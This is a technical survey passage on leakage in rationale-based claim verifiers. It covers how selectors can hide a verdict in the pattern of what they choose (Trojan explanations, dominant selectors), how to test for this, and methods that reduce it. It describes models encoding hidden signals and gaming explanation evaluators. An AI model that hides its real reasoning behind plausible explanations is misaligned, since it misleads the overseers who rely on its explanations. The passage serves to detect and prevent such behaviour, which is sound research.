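An invented example shows how the two differ. The claim is that both of Ann's parents were doctors. The document has one sentence about each parent, and each parent is equally likely to have been a doctor or a teacher. The selector can choose only one sentence. It checks the mother first and chooses the first sentence that describes a teacher. If neither parent was a teacher, it chooses the sentence about the mother.

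| Mother | Father | Verdict | Sentence passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Doctor | Supported | "Her mother was a doctor." |
| Doctor | Teacher | Refuted | "Her father was a teacher." |
| Teacher | Doctor | Refuted | "Her mother was a teacher." |
| Teacher | Teacher | Refuted | "Her mother was a teacher." |

The sentence "Her mother was a doctor" on its own leaves the claim with a 50% chance of being true. But this selector passes the sentence on only when both parents were doctors, so a verdict model that has learned this pattern can answer "supported" with certainty. This is label leakage. The selection also reveals the father's job, which is feature leakage.

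"Her father was a teacher" refutes the claim by itself, so the fact that the selector chose it adds no information about the verdict. The choice does reveal that her mother was a doctor, because otherwise the selector would have chosen the sentence about her mother. This is feature leakage without label leakage. Choosing "Her mother was a teacher" causes neither kind of leakage, because the selector would have chosen that sentence whatever the father's job was.

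The verdict model can be right every time here, even though it receives only half the evidence. If the selector always passed along the sentence about the mother, nothing would leak, but accuracy could be at most 75%. The selector's rule is natural because someone who looks for a counterexample and finds none might well quote a sentence that fits the claim. A reader who doesn't know about the search would think that evidence weak.

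Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector is free of both kinds of leakage exactly when the probability of each selection depends only on the text selected, so that rewriting the rest of the document would not change it. Almost any selector that compares sentences and picks the best one breaks this rule. For example, selecting the sentence about Crawford's divorces suggests that the document has no plainer sentence about her marriages. This sort of feature leakage is mostly harmless to the verdict.

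They also argue that feature leakage implies label leakage whenever the features correlate with the label. That seems too strong. If the selected text settles the claim, the probability of the correct verdict given that text is already 1, and the selection cannot raise it. Label leakage is possible only when the text leaves the verdict uncertain, so a builder has most reason to worry about rationales that don't settle the claim.

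*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines encoding in almost the same way as label leakage. One type it describes is easy to overlook because every selected sentence is relevant. Suppose the first sentence of a document says that an old law bans Sunday trading, the second says that a new law allows it, and the third says whether the new law has taken effect. The claim is that shops may open on Sundays. A selector can read the third sentence and pass on only the sentence about the law in force. The verdict will be correct, but the reader won't see the sentence that determined which law applies.

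Joint training also favours selections that carry the verdict. Jethani and colleagues prove that if some features only determine which other features matter, and each case uses a different set of those other features, the best solution under a length penalty leaves out the features that determine which set matters. *Hide&Seek* (2026) shows that joint methods can still leak the verdict without these restrictions on the number of labels or the sets of features.

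Language models make similar omissions without such training. Puli and colleagues prompted Llama 3 with short reviews that used one adjective for the writer's day and another for a film, followed by a sentence that sometimes said to swap them. They asked the model for the sentiment and all the words it was based on. For over 70% of the data, the model selected the adjective that applied to the film but omitted the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

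### Trojan explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg describe three forms of what they call a Trojan explanation, a rationale that carries information in a way its readers would not expect.

The mask pattern alone can give the verdict. For example, the selector might choose odd-numbered sentences for one verdict and even-numbered sentences for the other. It might also choose text near the start of the document for supported claims and near the end for refuted ones, or select more text for one verdict than for the other. Fixing the length of the selection stops the selector from encoding the verdict in the amount of text, but not in its position.

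The second form uses an arbitrary link between tokens and verdicts, such as selecting commas for "supported" and full stops for "refuted". The number of capital letters or the distance between dashes could also encode the verdict. Removing the unselected text does not stop these codes, because the signal is in the words and punctuation that remain.

In the third form, one verdict becomes the default. Suppose the claim is that Crawford married five times. The selector finds the sentence that refutes it but instead gives the verdict model the one about her children. The verdict model has learned to answer "refuted" whenever the selected text doesn't support the claim, so it reaches the right verdict from a sentence that doesn't refute it. The two-verdict version of FEVER allows this because it has no claims with insufficient evidence. If training included such claims, "not enough information"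 could become the default instead, but a lack of evidence is at least a proper reason for that verdict.

Whether a rationale is a Trojan depends partly on the reader, so no formula can cover every case. However, Jacovi and Goldberg found that a separate classifier could often predict a system's verdict from its mask alone better than chance. They point out that this shows the signal was available, but not that the verdict model used it. A mask can correlate with the verdict for innocent reasons, for instance if Wikipedia pages tend to put a certain kind of fact in their first sentence.

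### The dominant selector

A selector can also control the verdict through text that seems to justify it. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector. It reaches an answer from one passage, A, then gives the verdict model another passage, B, chosen to lead it to the same answer.

They give the example of a review that describes an interesting film about the history of Iran and says the writer was only disappointed that it was so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it chooses a negative label. But it was trained to imitate human rationales, which tend not to include a country's name, so it passes on "disappointed" instead. The system appears to have simply misread that word, but changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have changed the prediction.

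In claim verification, passage B could be a denial. Suppose the claim is that a minister took a bribe, and the selector has learned to associate the newspaper that reported it with false claims. The selector predicts "refuted" and passes on the sentence "The minister denied the report." Ministers may deny true and false reports equally often, in which case a denial is not evidence either way. But if this selector passes on a denial only after predicting "refuted", and is right in 90% of those cases, then 90% of the claims that reach the verdict model with a denial are refuted. The verdict model learns to predict "refuted" when it sees a denial, and the rationale never includes the newspaper's name.

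This is label leakage, but it doesn't require a secret code, because a verdict model that accepted denials as true would give the same answer without having learned anything about the selector. Puli and colleagues describe a similar case with the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." A selector can use "not great" to identify the review as negative, then select "terrible" because that word is a more reliable sign of a bad review, even though here it describes the day.

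Rationales like this are easy to build deliberately. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) builds them using only a model's predicted labels and a measure of how strongly each token correlates with each label. The risk is greatest for documents with evidence on both sides, because a selector can always find a sentence that supports the verdict it has already reached. If someone objects that the verifier ignored the opposing evidence, a developer who checks only the verdict model will find that it judged the selected sentence correctly.

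### Training the two models separately

In joint training, the verdict loss rewards the selector for any choice that the verdict model can interpret, including an arbitrary code such as selecting odd-numbered sentences for one verdict and even-numbered sentences for another. Training the selector separately removes this reward. A pipeline's selector learns to match gold rationales, and FRESH takes its selections from the scores of a support model that never interacts with the final verdict model.

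But the verdict model still learns from the selector's output. Cross-entropy trains the model to estimate how often each verdict occurs with each rationale in its training data. This probability, p(y | *x_S*, selector chose *S*), includes any label leakage. If the selections correlate with the verdicts more than the text's content explains, a sufficiently flexible verdict model will use that correlation, even if nothing encouraged the selector to create it.

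Zheng and colleagues construct a case in which the final classifier is trained last:

1. Train a classifier on full texts.
2. Build a selector that passes on the first word if that classifier predicts a positive label, and the first two words if it predicts a negative one.
3. Train a second classifier to predict the first one's label from the selected words.

The second classifier should be as accurate as the first, although the words it receives may be meaningless. To hide the problem, the selector could instead pass on the three most positive or three most negative words, depending on the first classifier's prediction. These rationales would have a fixed length and look sensible. A single neural network could learn to imitate both the first classifier and the selection rule, so that nothing in the finished system would reveal the earlier prediction.

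In FRESH, a model first classifies the full text, and the extract then depends on that model's scores. If those scores favour words that support the predicted verdict, the result is a dominant selector. Jacovi and Goldberg predicted FRESH's labels from its masks at rates above chance on all six datasets they tried, though only slightly on some.

A selector that imitates annotators may also learn any label leakage in the gold rationales, like that in e-SNLI. Separate training makes arbitrary codes much less likely, but it does little against a selector that favours evidence for a verdict it has already predicted. A stricter separation, a remedy discussed later, is to train the verdict model on randomly chosen text instead of the selector's output.

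Zheng and colleagues argue that the problem arises because nobody can explain the selector. If we understood how it worked, we could see that it had classified the text first and reject it. Without that understanding, they argue, accepting its rationale is no different from accepting an unexplained verdict. They compare a rationale to the internal vector from which an image classifier makes its final prediction. The vector also condenses the input and has some recognizable structure, but few people would call it an explanation, because an opaque network produced it.

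The comparison is less convincing for claim verification. A reader can check whether "Crawford married four times" supports the claim without knowing why the selector chose it, which isn't possible with an image vector. But the reader can't check whether the selector left out a sentence that supports the opposite verdict, so Zheng and colleagues' argument is strongest where the evidence is mixed or incomplete.

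### Signals from random selection

Codes can arise even when the data has no flaws. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that the selector itself can introduce a false correlation. Because the selector determines which text ends up in the rationales, a pattern that is unrelated to the label in the full documents can be correlated with it in the rationales. They say earlier work missed this by treating the selected rationales as an ordinary sample of labelled text.

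Suppose half of all documents support their claims and half refute them, and every document contains both a sentence that starts with "She" and one that doesn't, so the word's presence in a document doesn't predict the verdict. Now suppose an untrained selector happens to pass on a "She" sentence for 60% of supported claims and 40% of refuted ones. Then 60% of the rationales that start with "She" belong to supported claims. The verdict model begins to treat the word as weak evidence of support, and training then rewards the selector for choosing "She" sentences more often for supported claims. The rates may eventually reach 90% and 10%, making the word a useful signal of the verdict, but one created by the two models' training.

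Liu and colleagues give a real example of a rationale that may have arisen this way. A system trained to judge a beer's appearance selected a single full stop from a review and correctly predicted a positive rating. They describe the example as cherry-picked.

They also ran an experiment on reviews of beer aroma. They removed the prediction goal from the selector, so that it picked about 10% of each review at random, and trained a verdict model on these fragments. Its accuracy on the training reviews reached about 95%, close to that of a model trained on full reviews. When they gave the same fragments to the model trained on full reviews, it was right only about 58% of the time. They conclude that the fragments contained little real evidence and that the first model had learned trivial patterns.

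The 95% did not carry over to the validation reviews. Truly random selections can't encode a label, so much of that figure is probably memorization of the training data. The 58% may also understate the evidence in the fragments, because the full-text model had never trained on such broken text. The experiment does show that a verdict model readily learns from meaningless rationales, which the selector produces early in joint training. Unlike memorized noise, a code in the selections can keep working on new documents, because the selector keeps producing the signal.

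### Why a working code may not be learned

Even if all of this is true, real verifiers may not use codes much. *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, a thesis, proves that select-then-predict models can give unfaithful rationales, but the proof doesn't show how often training produces them. The lemma about single features describes the best possible solution, and training often stops well short of it.

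Jethani and colleagues' own results show this. On synthetic data, their theory predicts that joint methods will never select the feature that determines which others matter. The three joint methods they tested selected it between 24% and 62% of the time. They attribute this to incomplete training in one method and a high limit on the number of selected features in another. On images of handwritten digits, a joint method called INVASE selected nearly the same pixels for every digit, apparently because it trained poorly with so many features.

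When the verdict model is a pretrained language model, genuine evidence is also easier to use than a code at the start of training. The model can already partly interpret "Crawford married four times", whereas a code has no meaning until both models have adapted to it. The digit classifiers had no pretraining, and a single pixel gave them almost nothing to use besides a code. On FEVER, one sentence usually settles the claim, so using a code would be little more accurate than reading that sentence.

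The accuracy figures partly support this view. A selector with a perfect code could classify the claim from the whole document and transmit the answer, so the system should be about as accurate as a full-text model. If the two models in Sparse IB had developed such a code, most of Sparse IB's accuracy gap to the full-text model on FEVER should have disappeared.

The selector could still encode the verdict for only some claims. The verdict model could read the evidence for easy claims and rely on the selector's signals for harder ones, such as those that need several sentences of evidence. Its overall accuracy would then look like that of any imperfect verifier.

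## Testing a trained verifier for leakage

A verifier that encodes only some of its verdicts in its selections can be as accurate as one that encodes none, so a builder has to test the selections themselves. The five tests below are ordered by how much they require. The first needs only the masks and verdicts of a trained verifier, and the last needs several extra models.

### Predicting the verdict from the mask

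If the mask alone encodes the verdict, another model should be able to learn to predict the verdict from it. A builder can run the verifier on a few thousand claims, save each mask and verdict, and discard the text. The builder then trains a small classifier to predict the verdict from the mask's ones and zeros, and measures its accuracy on new claims. The training target should be the verifier's own verdict, even when it is wrong, because that is the verdict a leaking mask would encode.

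Jacovi and Goldberg ran this test on three systems: the jointly trained system of Lei and colleagues, HardKuma (another jointly trained system, by Bastings, Aziz and Titov) and FRESH. The table shows the percentage of cases in which their classifier predicted the system's decision. A dash means training did not converge.

| Dataset | Chance | Lei and colleagues | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
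| AGNews (news topics) | 25 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.35 |
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 50 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.22 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 50 | 69.11 | – | 54.23 |
| Elec (product reviews) | 50 | 60.75 | – | 58.38 |
| Evidence Inference | 33.33 | 33.45 | – | 38.88 |
| 20News (news topics) | 5 | – | 9.45 | 11.11 |

FRESH trains its components separately. Its masks revealed less than those of Lei and colleagues' system on four of the five datasets with results for both, but more on Evidence Inference.

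Jacovi and Goldberg stress that these results do not prove that the verdict model uses the signal. Chance is also too low a baseline. A mask is as long as its document, so if sports stories tend to be short, the classifier can guess the topic from the length. The system may also predict some labels more often than others, in which case a classifier can beat chance by always guessing the most common one. A fairer baseline is the same classifier trained on random masks for the same documents, because these masks have the same lengths but contain no information about what the selector chose.

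The test can also miss a code. Suppose the selector picks an odd-numbered sentence when the claim's wording suggests the right verdict, and an even-numbered one when it suggests the wrong verdict. A verdict model that sees the claim and the sentence's position can then be right every time. But if the wording is equally reliable for supported and refuted claims, odd-numbered sentences are equally common for both, and a classifier that sees only the mask can't detect the code. The classifier should therefore read the claim as well, and the builder should compare it with a model that reads only the claim.

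If the verdict model receives a new string that contains only the selected sentences, it can't see their original positions, so any code has to lie in the rationale's visible features. Jacovi and Goldberg tested for this by counting commas, full stops, dashes, capital letters and a few other symbols in each rationale, along with its length. From these counts, a classifier predicted the AGNews decisions of Lei and colleagues' system 46.83% of the time, HardKuma's 47.69% and FRESH's 43.29%. The same counts from the full articles gave 41.39%, so selection added about two to six points. Some of this gain may not be leakage, because a selector that rightly picks out a football score also picks out its dash.

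A builder can test whether the verdict model uses a signal by changing the signal and running the model again. If a verdict depends on what the selected sentence says, it should rarely change when the builder deletes commas from the rationale or, if the model sees positions, moves the sentence to another position.

### Withholding something indispensable

A stronger test withholds information that the verdict model needs. If its verdicts are still mostly right, the missing information must have reached it through the selection. Laura Holvoet ran this test in her TU Delft master's thesis, *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, defended in May 2025.

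Holvoet trained Sparse IB models on the two-verdict version of FEVER, with 26,990 training claims for each verdict. The selector chose 10% or 20% of the tokens from the claim and document together. Most verifiers always pass the whole claim to the verdict model, but here the verdict model saw only the claim tokens that the selector chose. Holvoet then added the number of selected claim tokens to the training loss as a penalty.

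A verdict model should perform very poorly without the claim. BERT reached a validation accuracy of 0.93 when it read both the claim and the document, but only 0.53 when it was trained on documents without claims. At each of the two budgets, the best penalised model selected none of the claim and still reached 0.82. These two models scored 0.80 and 0.78 on the test set, compared with 0.56 for the model trained without claims. Their selections must have given the verdict model information about the claim or the verdict.

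Some penalised runs did worse. Accuracy ranged from 0.70 to 0.82 over ten runs. Nine of them selected at most 2% of the claim, but one still selected 49%.

The penalty pushes the two components towards a code, so these runs show only what joint training can produce. The 14 runs without the penalty are better evidence of what it usually produces. They selected from 2% to 94% of the claim, with validation accuracies from 0.78 to 0.88. The two lowest selected 2% and 4% of the claim, although nothing in their training discouraged them from selecting it, and had validation accuracies of 0.85 and 0.86. On the test set they scored 0.75 and 0.77, still about 20 points above the model without claims.

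Holvoet could not find the code by reading the rationales. The penalised models favoured nouns and numbers, rarely selected verbs and often repeated words. One rationale consisted almost entirely of "papua", "guinea" and "indonesia". Holvoet also tried to estimate how much each word contributed to the verdict, but the results were inconclusive, partly because the method needed too much computation. Holvoet suspects that the mask encodes the verdict but leaves that analysis to future work. Training a classifier on these masks would test this with little computation.

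Holvoet repeats the experiment on MultiRC, where the indispensable part is the question with its proposed answer. Penalised models that selected none of it had validation accuracies of 0.58 to 0.60, against 0.74 for a full-text model. This is weaker evidence because Holvoet did not train a model on the passages alone, and one might score nearly as well as the penalised models.

If a verifier always passes the claim to the predictor, a builder can instead withhold the gold sentences by penalizing the selector for choosing them, while still letting it read them. The right baseline is a model trained on the claim and randomly chosen sentences that annotators did not mark as evidence. This version of the test is less sensitive, because a model that reads only the claim already gets about 79% of these verdicts right, and some unmarked sentences are good evidence. It would be more sensitive with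 claims whose wording gives no hint of the verdict.

### Giving the rationales to an independent model

A private code between a selector and its verdict model should mean nothing to a model that never trained with that selector. Holvoet uses this idea to define a "degree of unfaithfulness":

u = accuracy of the verifier's own verdict model − accuracy of an independent model

Both models read the same rationales. In the thesis, the independent model is the BERT model trained on full claims and documents. The table shows validation accuracy for some of the runs.

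| Run | Share of claim selected | Own verdict model | Independent model | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised, 10% budget | 0% | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Penalised, 20% budget | 0% | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| No penalty, 10% budget | 2% | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| No penalty, 10% budget | 90% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| No penalty, 20% budget | 4% | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| No penalty, 20% budget | 93% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.00 |

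Without the penalty, *u* averaged 0.21 at the 10% budget and 0.11 at the 20% budget. This was hard to detect from accuracy, since the table's two runs at the 20% budget differ by only two points in accuracy but by 37 points in *u*.

But *u* also rises when the independent model fails for other reasons. The model was trained on whole claims and documents, so a list of scattered words is unfamiliar to it. This seems to have mattered a great deal, because the model scored exactly 0.49 on the rationales of 12 different runs. Answering "supported" every time would also score 0.49, since 3,019 of the 6,122 validation claims are supported. The model probably gave the same verdict every time because the claim was missing. If so, it would have scored 0.49 whatever else the rationales contained, and a *u* of 0.33 adds little to the accuracy of 0.82.

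A builder can measure this effect by giving the independent model some gold rationales in the same format. In Carton and colleagues' experiment, a BERT model trained on full FEVER documents lost less than one point when it read only the gold rationales, so unfamiliar input is probably a small problem when rationales are whole sentences. Verdict models from other training runs could also serve as the independent model, because they were trained on short extracts and Holvoet expects separate runs to learn different codes.

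The second confound is that the selection itself can reveal the verdict. For the claim "Harris Jayaraj is Indian", one penalised model selected "Harris", "Jayaraj", "Indian" and "Telugu" from the document, which nearly restates the claim. The selector may have only looked for document words that also appear in the claim, and the verdict model may have learned that a good match usually means "supported". If the claim had called him Canadian, the selector would have found no match for "Canadian".

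This would be feature leakage, because the choice of words reveals the hidden claim, and the selector would not need to have worked out the verdict. By the definitions of Oosterhuis and colleagues, it would also be label leakage, since the words "Harris Jayaraj Indian" don't indicate the verdict until we know why the selector chose them. If a verifier always passes the claim to the verdict model, the selector has no need to encode the claim in its choice of words. But a selector that classifies the claim and encodes the result would be a problem in any design. Word matching does not easily explain every example, though. For the claim that *Wish Upon* "did not star ryan phillipe", the penalised model selected his name, several unrelated words and nothing that suggests a negation, and the verdict model still correctly answered "refuted".

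A *u* of zero doesn't rule out leakage. In the earlier example, the selector passes on a short sentence about Crawford's marriages for true claims and a long one for false claims. The independent model would do well because both sentences are good evidence, but the verifier's own verdict model might still use only their length. The two models can also be equally accurate but right about different claims, so a builder should also count how often their verdicts differ.

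### An evaluator trained on random selections

The ideal independent model would be used to short extracts without having learned any selector's habits. Retraining a model on the verifier's own rationales makes the format familiar, but Jethani and colleagues point out that the new model can then learn the code as well. Their alternative, EVAL-X, trains an evaluator on random selections. For each training example, it keeps each feature with probability 0.5, hides the rest, and trains the evaluator to

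maximise the average of log q(y | r ⊙ x)

where *r* is the random mask and *q* is the probability that the evaluator gives to the correct label *y*. The mask does not depend on the text, so the presence of a sentence tells the evaluator nothing beyond what the sentence says. Jethani and colleagues show that a perfectly trained evaluator gives the true probability of the label for any selection. The builder then runs it on the verifier's rationales, and a large fall in accuracy suggests a code.

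This test exposed L2X's one-pixel code for handwritten digits. On the same images, INVASE fell from 93.1% to 50.3%. On chest X-rays showing either a normal or an enlarged heart, L2X fell from 75.0% to 54.0%, little better than guessing. Two radiologists ranked four methods' selections on 50 of these X-rays and also put L2X last on average.

For claim verification, the evaluator should always train on the whole claim and a random subset of the document's sentences. Keeping each sentence with probability 0.5 is a poor choice because the evaluator would rarely train on anything as short as a typical rationale. In a 12-sentence document, this method leaves exactly one sentence only 0.3% of the time and exactly two only 1.6% of the time. A low score could then simply mean that the evaluator is bad at short texts. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) requires only that every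 subset has some chance of appearing during training. A builder can therefore draw the number of sentences first, often one or two, and then draw the sentences themselves.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* describes a method that games this test by selecting the words in a film review most typical of a model's predicted label. With ten words, the evaluator's accuracy was 83.7%, compared with 92.5% for the model itself. The paper counts only a drop of more than 10% as detection, so these rationales passed. With 100 words, the evaluator reached 92.4%. Someone with access to the evaluator can do even better by searching each review for a single word that makes the evaluator give the desired label.

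The typical words carry real information about the label, so the evaluator is not simply wrong to use them, but the method selected them to support a decision it had already made. EVAL-X is good at detecting arbitrary codes, such as a background pixel that stands for a digit, but it can miss selective use of real evidence.

Comparing probabilities as well as accuracies can reveal leakage that accuracy alone misses. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath imagine a hospital note that gives a patient a 55% chance of readmission. If an extract leaves out the word "denies" from "denies chest pain", the chance may appear to be 80%. The predicted outcome is the same, so accuracy would not change. A builder can run the evaluator on the rationale and on the full document, and look for rationales that make it much more confident than the document does.

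### Measuring encoding directly

Puli and colleagues define encoding in a way that covers selective evidence as well as arbitrary codes. Let *v* be a set of sentences and *x_v* their text, and let *E* be 1 if the selector chooses exactly that set and 0 otherwise. A selector encodes if, for some of the selections it actually makes,

y and E are not independent given x_v

They prove that this happens exactly when two conditions hold. The text of the chosen sentences does not by itself guarantee that the selector would choose them, and learning whether it did changes the probability of the verdict.

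The earlier example of Ann's parents meets both conditions. The claim is that both were doctors, and the selector chooses "Her mother was a doctor" only if it finds no teacher. A document can contain that sentence without the selector choosing it. The claim is true when the selector chooses that sentence and false when it chooses the one about her father.

Puli and colleagues turn the definition into a score called ENCODE-METER. For each selection, it measures how much information *E* gives about the verdict once the text is known, and then averages over selections. It is zero only if the selector does not encode. They subtract a multiple of it from the EVAL-X score (here the average log probability of the correct verdict) to get a combined score, STRIPE-X:

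STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × ENCODE-METER

They set α to 20. A selector that does not encode always scores at least as well as guessing from the overall frequency of each verdict, so a lower score is a sign of encoding. In the example, a quarter of the claims are true, so the threshold is −0.56. The table compares three selectors, using natural logarithms and exact probabilities.

| Selector | EVAL-X | ENCODE-METER | STRIPE-X |
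|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for a teacher first | −0.17 | 0.17 | −3.64 |
| Always passes on the mother's sentence | −0.35 | 0 | −0.35 |
| Passes on both sentences | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On its own, EVAL-X scores the selector that looks for a teacher higher than the one that always passes on the mother's sentence, although only the first leaks. Puli and colleagues prove that a selector with the best possible EVAL-X score does not encode. But a selector with a tight length limit usually can't reach that score, and below it, a selector that encodes can outrank one that doesn't. The theorem also concerns log probabilities from a perfect evaluator, so it does not conflict with the film-review rationales, which matched the model's accuracy under an evaluator trained on data.

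Puli and colleagues tested the scores on images made of four patches, in which the colour of one side determined which of two animal pictures gave the label. Selecting only the relevant animal hides the colour that made it relevant. This selection scored −0.41 on EVAL-X, higher than the −0.61 for a selector that always chose the same patch. On STRIPE-X it scored −0.87, lower than the fixed selector's −0.61. STRIPE-X also flagged REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues designed to avoid codes but which had learned to select the relevant animal and leave out the colour on every image. The Llama 3 rationales described earlier, which usually left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied to the film, scored −2.78 on STRIPE-X, below the threshold of −0.69.

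In practice, a builder has to estimate ENCODE-METER with trained models. Because statistical dependence is symmetric, a classifier can predict the selection from the verdict instead of the verdict from the selection. For a verifier that selects one sentence, the classifier takes the claim and a sentence as input and predicts whether the selector would choose that sentence. If adding the verdict to the input improves its predictions, the selector encodes the verdict in its choice of sentence.

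This is manageable with 12 sentences to choose from. With token masks, almost every selection is unique, so the classifier has too few examples of each. Puli and colleagues limited their Llama 3 test to the five most common selections. They also warn that poorly fitted models can produce wrong scores. A large α magnifies any error in ENCODE-METER and can cause the test to flag a selector that doesn't encode, while a small α can cause it to miss one that does. The whole procedure is worth checking on a selector that encodes by design and on one that picks sentences at random.

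Scores based on deleting the rationale, such as comprehensiveness, cannot replace these tests. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* raised one such score on FEVER from 0.09 to 0.91 while barely changing the verdicts.

### What a pass would establish

A verifier that passes all five tests probably doesn't use an arbitrary code for a large share of its verdicts, but it might still use one occasionally. On a test set of 6,111 claims, an accuracy of about 90% has a standard error of 0.4 points, so a code that determines one verdict in a hundred could easily go unnoticed. Oosterhuis and colleagues note that a single pair of inputs can prove that a selector leaks, but proving that it doesn't requires ruling out every such pair.

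The result also applies only to the model tested. Holvoet's runs differed only in random seed, but the gap ranged from too small to measure to 37 points, so anyone who retrains a verifier has to test it again.

The choice of test documents matters just as much, because all these tests depend on the data. In FEVER, a sentence that contradicts the claim nearly always means the claim is refuted. A selector that first picks "refuted" and then finds a contradicting sentence adds no information there, so it would pass. On news reports with evidence for and against the claim, the same selector could omit the evidence against its verdict. A builder who expects such documents should include them in the test set and check whether the evaluator is as uncertain given the rationale as given the whole report.

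## Reducing leakage

If a verifier fails the leakage tests, its builder has to change how the selector and the verdict model work together. Some remedies keep the verdict model from learning patterns in the selector's choices, some add an adversary during training, and some limit what the selector can read before it chooses. The builder can also give up the bottleneck and claim less about the rationale. Most of these remedies target arbitrary codes, such as a full stop that stands for "supported", and few do much about a selector that picks real evidence to fit a verdict it has already reached.

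### Keeping the verdict model independent

A code works only if the verdict model learns to read it. REAL-X, a method from Jethani and colleagues, prevents this by never training the verdict model on the selector's choices. It trains the two models on different masks:

verdict model: maximise the average of log q(y | r ⊙ x)

selector: maximise the average of [log q(y | s ⊙ x) − λ × (number of features selected)]

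The first line trains the verdict model in the same way as the evaluator EVAL-X, described earlier. Here *r* is the random mask and *q* is the verdict model's probability for the correct label *y*. The second line updates only the selector, whose mask is *s*. If the selector selects the sentence about Crawford's photographs as a signal for "supported", the verdict model treats it like any randomly chosen sentence about photographs, so the signal has no effect.

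Jethani and colleagues found that fully training the verdict model before the selector works about as well as training the two together. This order should also prevent interlocking, because the verdict model has already been trained on every part of the document and no longer adapts to the selector.

To isolate the effect of the random masks, Jethani and colleagues built BASE-X, which trains its selector in the same way as REAL-X but trains its verdict model on the selections. On handwritten digits, REAL-X was 93.8% accurate and BASE-X 92.8%. EVAL-X's accuracy on the same models' selections was 86.7% for REAL-X and 56.9% for BASE-X. That comparison favours REAL-X because its verdict model was trained in the same way as EVAL-X. Two radiologists, who are more independent judges, ranked selections on chest X-rays and gave REAL-X an average rank of 1.08 out of four, with BASE-X next at 2.29.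 REAL-X does select more features that are irrelevant to the label. On one synthetic dataset, they made up 10.7% of its selections, compared with 1.3% for BASE-X.

With REAL-X, a selector can still choose evidence to suit its verdict. In the earlier example, the claim is that both of Ann's parents were doctors, and the selector can choose only one sentence. A verdict model trained on random sentences correctly gives the claim a 50% chance of being true when it sees "Her mother was a doctor". But the selector still reads both sentences, and it gets the best score by choosing a sentence about a teacher whenever there is one. The system is then right for all the refuted claims and half the supported ones, or 87.5% overall. Without leakage, the highest possible accuracy from one sentence is 75%.

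Oosterhuis and colleagues found the same kind of excess in an experiment. They used ten yes-or-no features, with all 1,024 combinations equally likely, and calculated almost exactly how well the best leak-free selector could predict the target from a given number of features. REAL-X and three other methods exceeded that limit, so all four must leak.

The random masks in a claim verifier would need the same change as EVAL-X's masks, so that the verdict model often trains on only one or two sentences.

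*The unfaithfulness loss.* In *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, Holvoet keeps joint training but adds a penalty when the verdict model disagrees with an independent one:

unfaithfulness loss = average of (z − z*)²

The penalty measures the difference between the verdict model's logits, *z*, and the logits *z\** of a full-text BERT model that receives the same rationale and whose weights stay fixed. It is large when the verdict depends on a private code between the selector and the verdict model. The penalty can shrink because the selector picks text that both models can interpret, or because the verdict model imitates the BERT model.

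For each budget on FEVER, the table gives averages over seven runs without the loss and five with it. Unfaithfulness is the accuracy gap between the verifier's own verdict model and the independent one. Overlap is the number of tokens in both the selected and gold rationales, divided by the number in either.

| Budget | Unfaithfulness without the loss | With the loss | Overlap without the loss | With the loss |
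|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Average accuracy stayed similar with the loss, and the runs became more consistent, selecting 60% to 98% of the claim compared with 2% to 94% without it. But at the 10% budget, the most accurate run with the loss was worse than the most accurate run without it, with higher unfaithfulness (0.12 compared with 0.03) and lower test accuracy (0.80 compared with 0.84). Someone who trained several models and kept the best one might have gained nothing from adding the loss.

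The improvement is also partly expected, because the loss directly reduces the gap that Holvoet then measures, apparently with the same independent model. A fairer test would use a different evaluator, such as one trained on random sentences. Much of the gain may also come from selecting more of the claim, because the independent model seems to give the same verdict every time without the claim. Most verifiers always pass on the whole claim, so they may gain less. If the selector picks genuine but one-sided evidence, both models will give similar predictions and the loss will be near zero.

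In *Learning Robust Rationales for Model Explainability*, Hu and Yu (2024) present G-RAT, which guides training with a second model that reads the whole text. The selector's target is this model's weight for each word, with random noise added to make word positions less useful for carrying a label. The verdict model learns to match the full-text model's prediction. Training starts with only the word weights and gradually shifts to only matching the prediction. A builder then discards the full-text model, so the exclusion guarantee holds.

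To test G-RAT, Hu and Yu first trained the selector to signal a beer review's rating by whether it selected the first word. Once this signal reached a set accuracy, they trained the whole system jointly as normal and measured how well its rationales agreed with human ones.

| Accuracy of the planted code | Smell, standard system | Smell, G-RAT | Palate, standard system | Palate, G-RAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
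| 55% | 61.6 | 74.7 | 0.2 | 62.1 |
| 65% | 45.9 | 73.6 | 0.2 | 59.6 |
| 70% | 43.1 | 71.9 | 0.2 | 50.4 |
| 75% | 1.9 | 58.5 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 5.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The scores are F1, out of 100. G-RAT recovers from a weak code but not a strong one. In the bottom row, its palate rationales barely overlap with the human ones, yet its accuracy is 86.9%.

In G-RAT, only the word weights can be expected to discourage the selector from using a code. Matching the full-text model's predictions doesn't discourage one, because a selector with a perfect code could transmit those predictions exactly. G-RAT phases out the word weights, so late in training nothing discourages a code that has survived or reappeared. The weights also come from a model that has already classified the full text, so they may favour words that fit its prediction, as the support model's scores can in FRESH.

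### Adding an opponent during training

In 2019, Yu, Chang and colleagues proposed complement control, which adds a third network that tries to predict the label from the text the selector left out. The selector's reward increases when this network fails. *Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as squeezing informative text out of the unselected part. If a selector signals "supported" by selecting a full stop and leaves out "Crawford married four times", the third network can predict the label from that sentence, which lowers the selector's reward.

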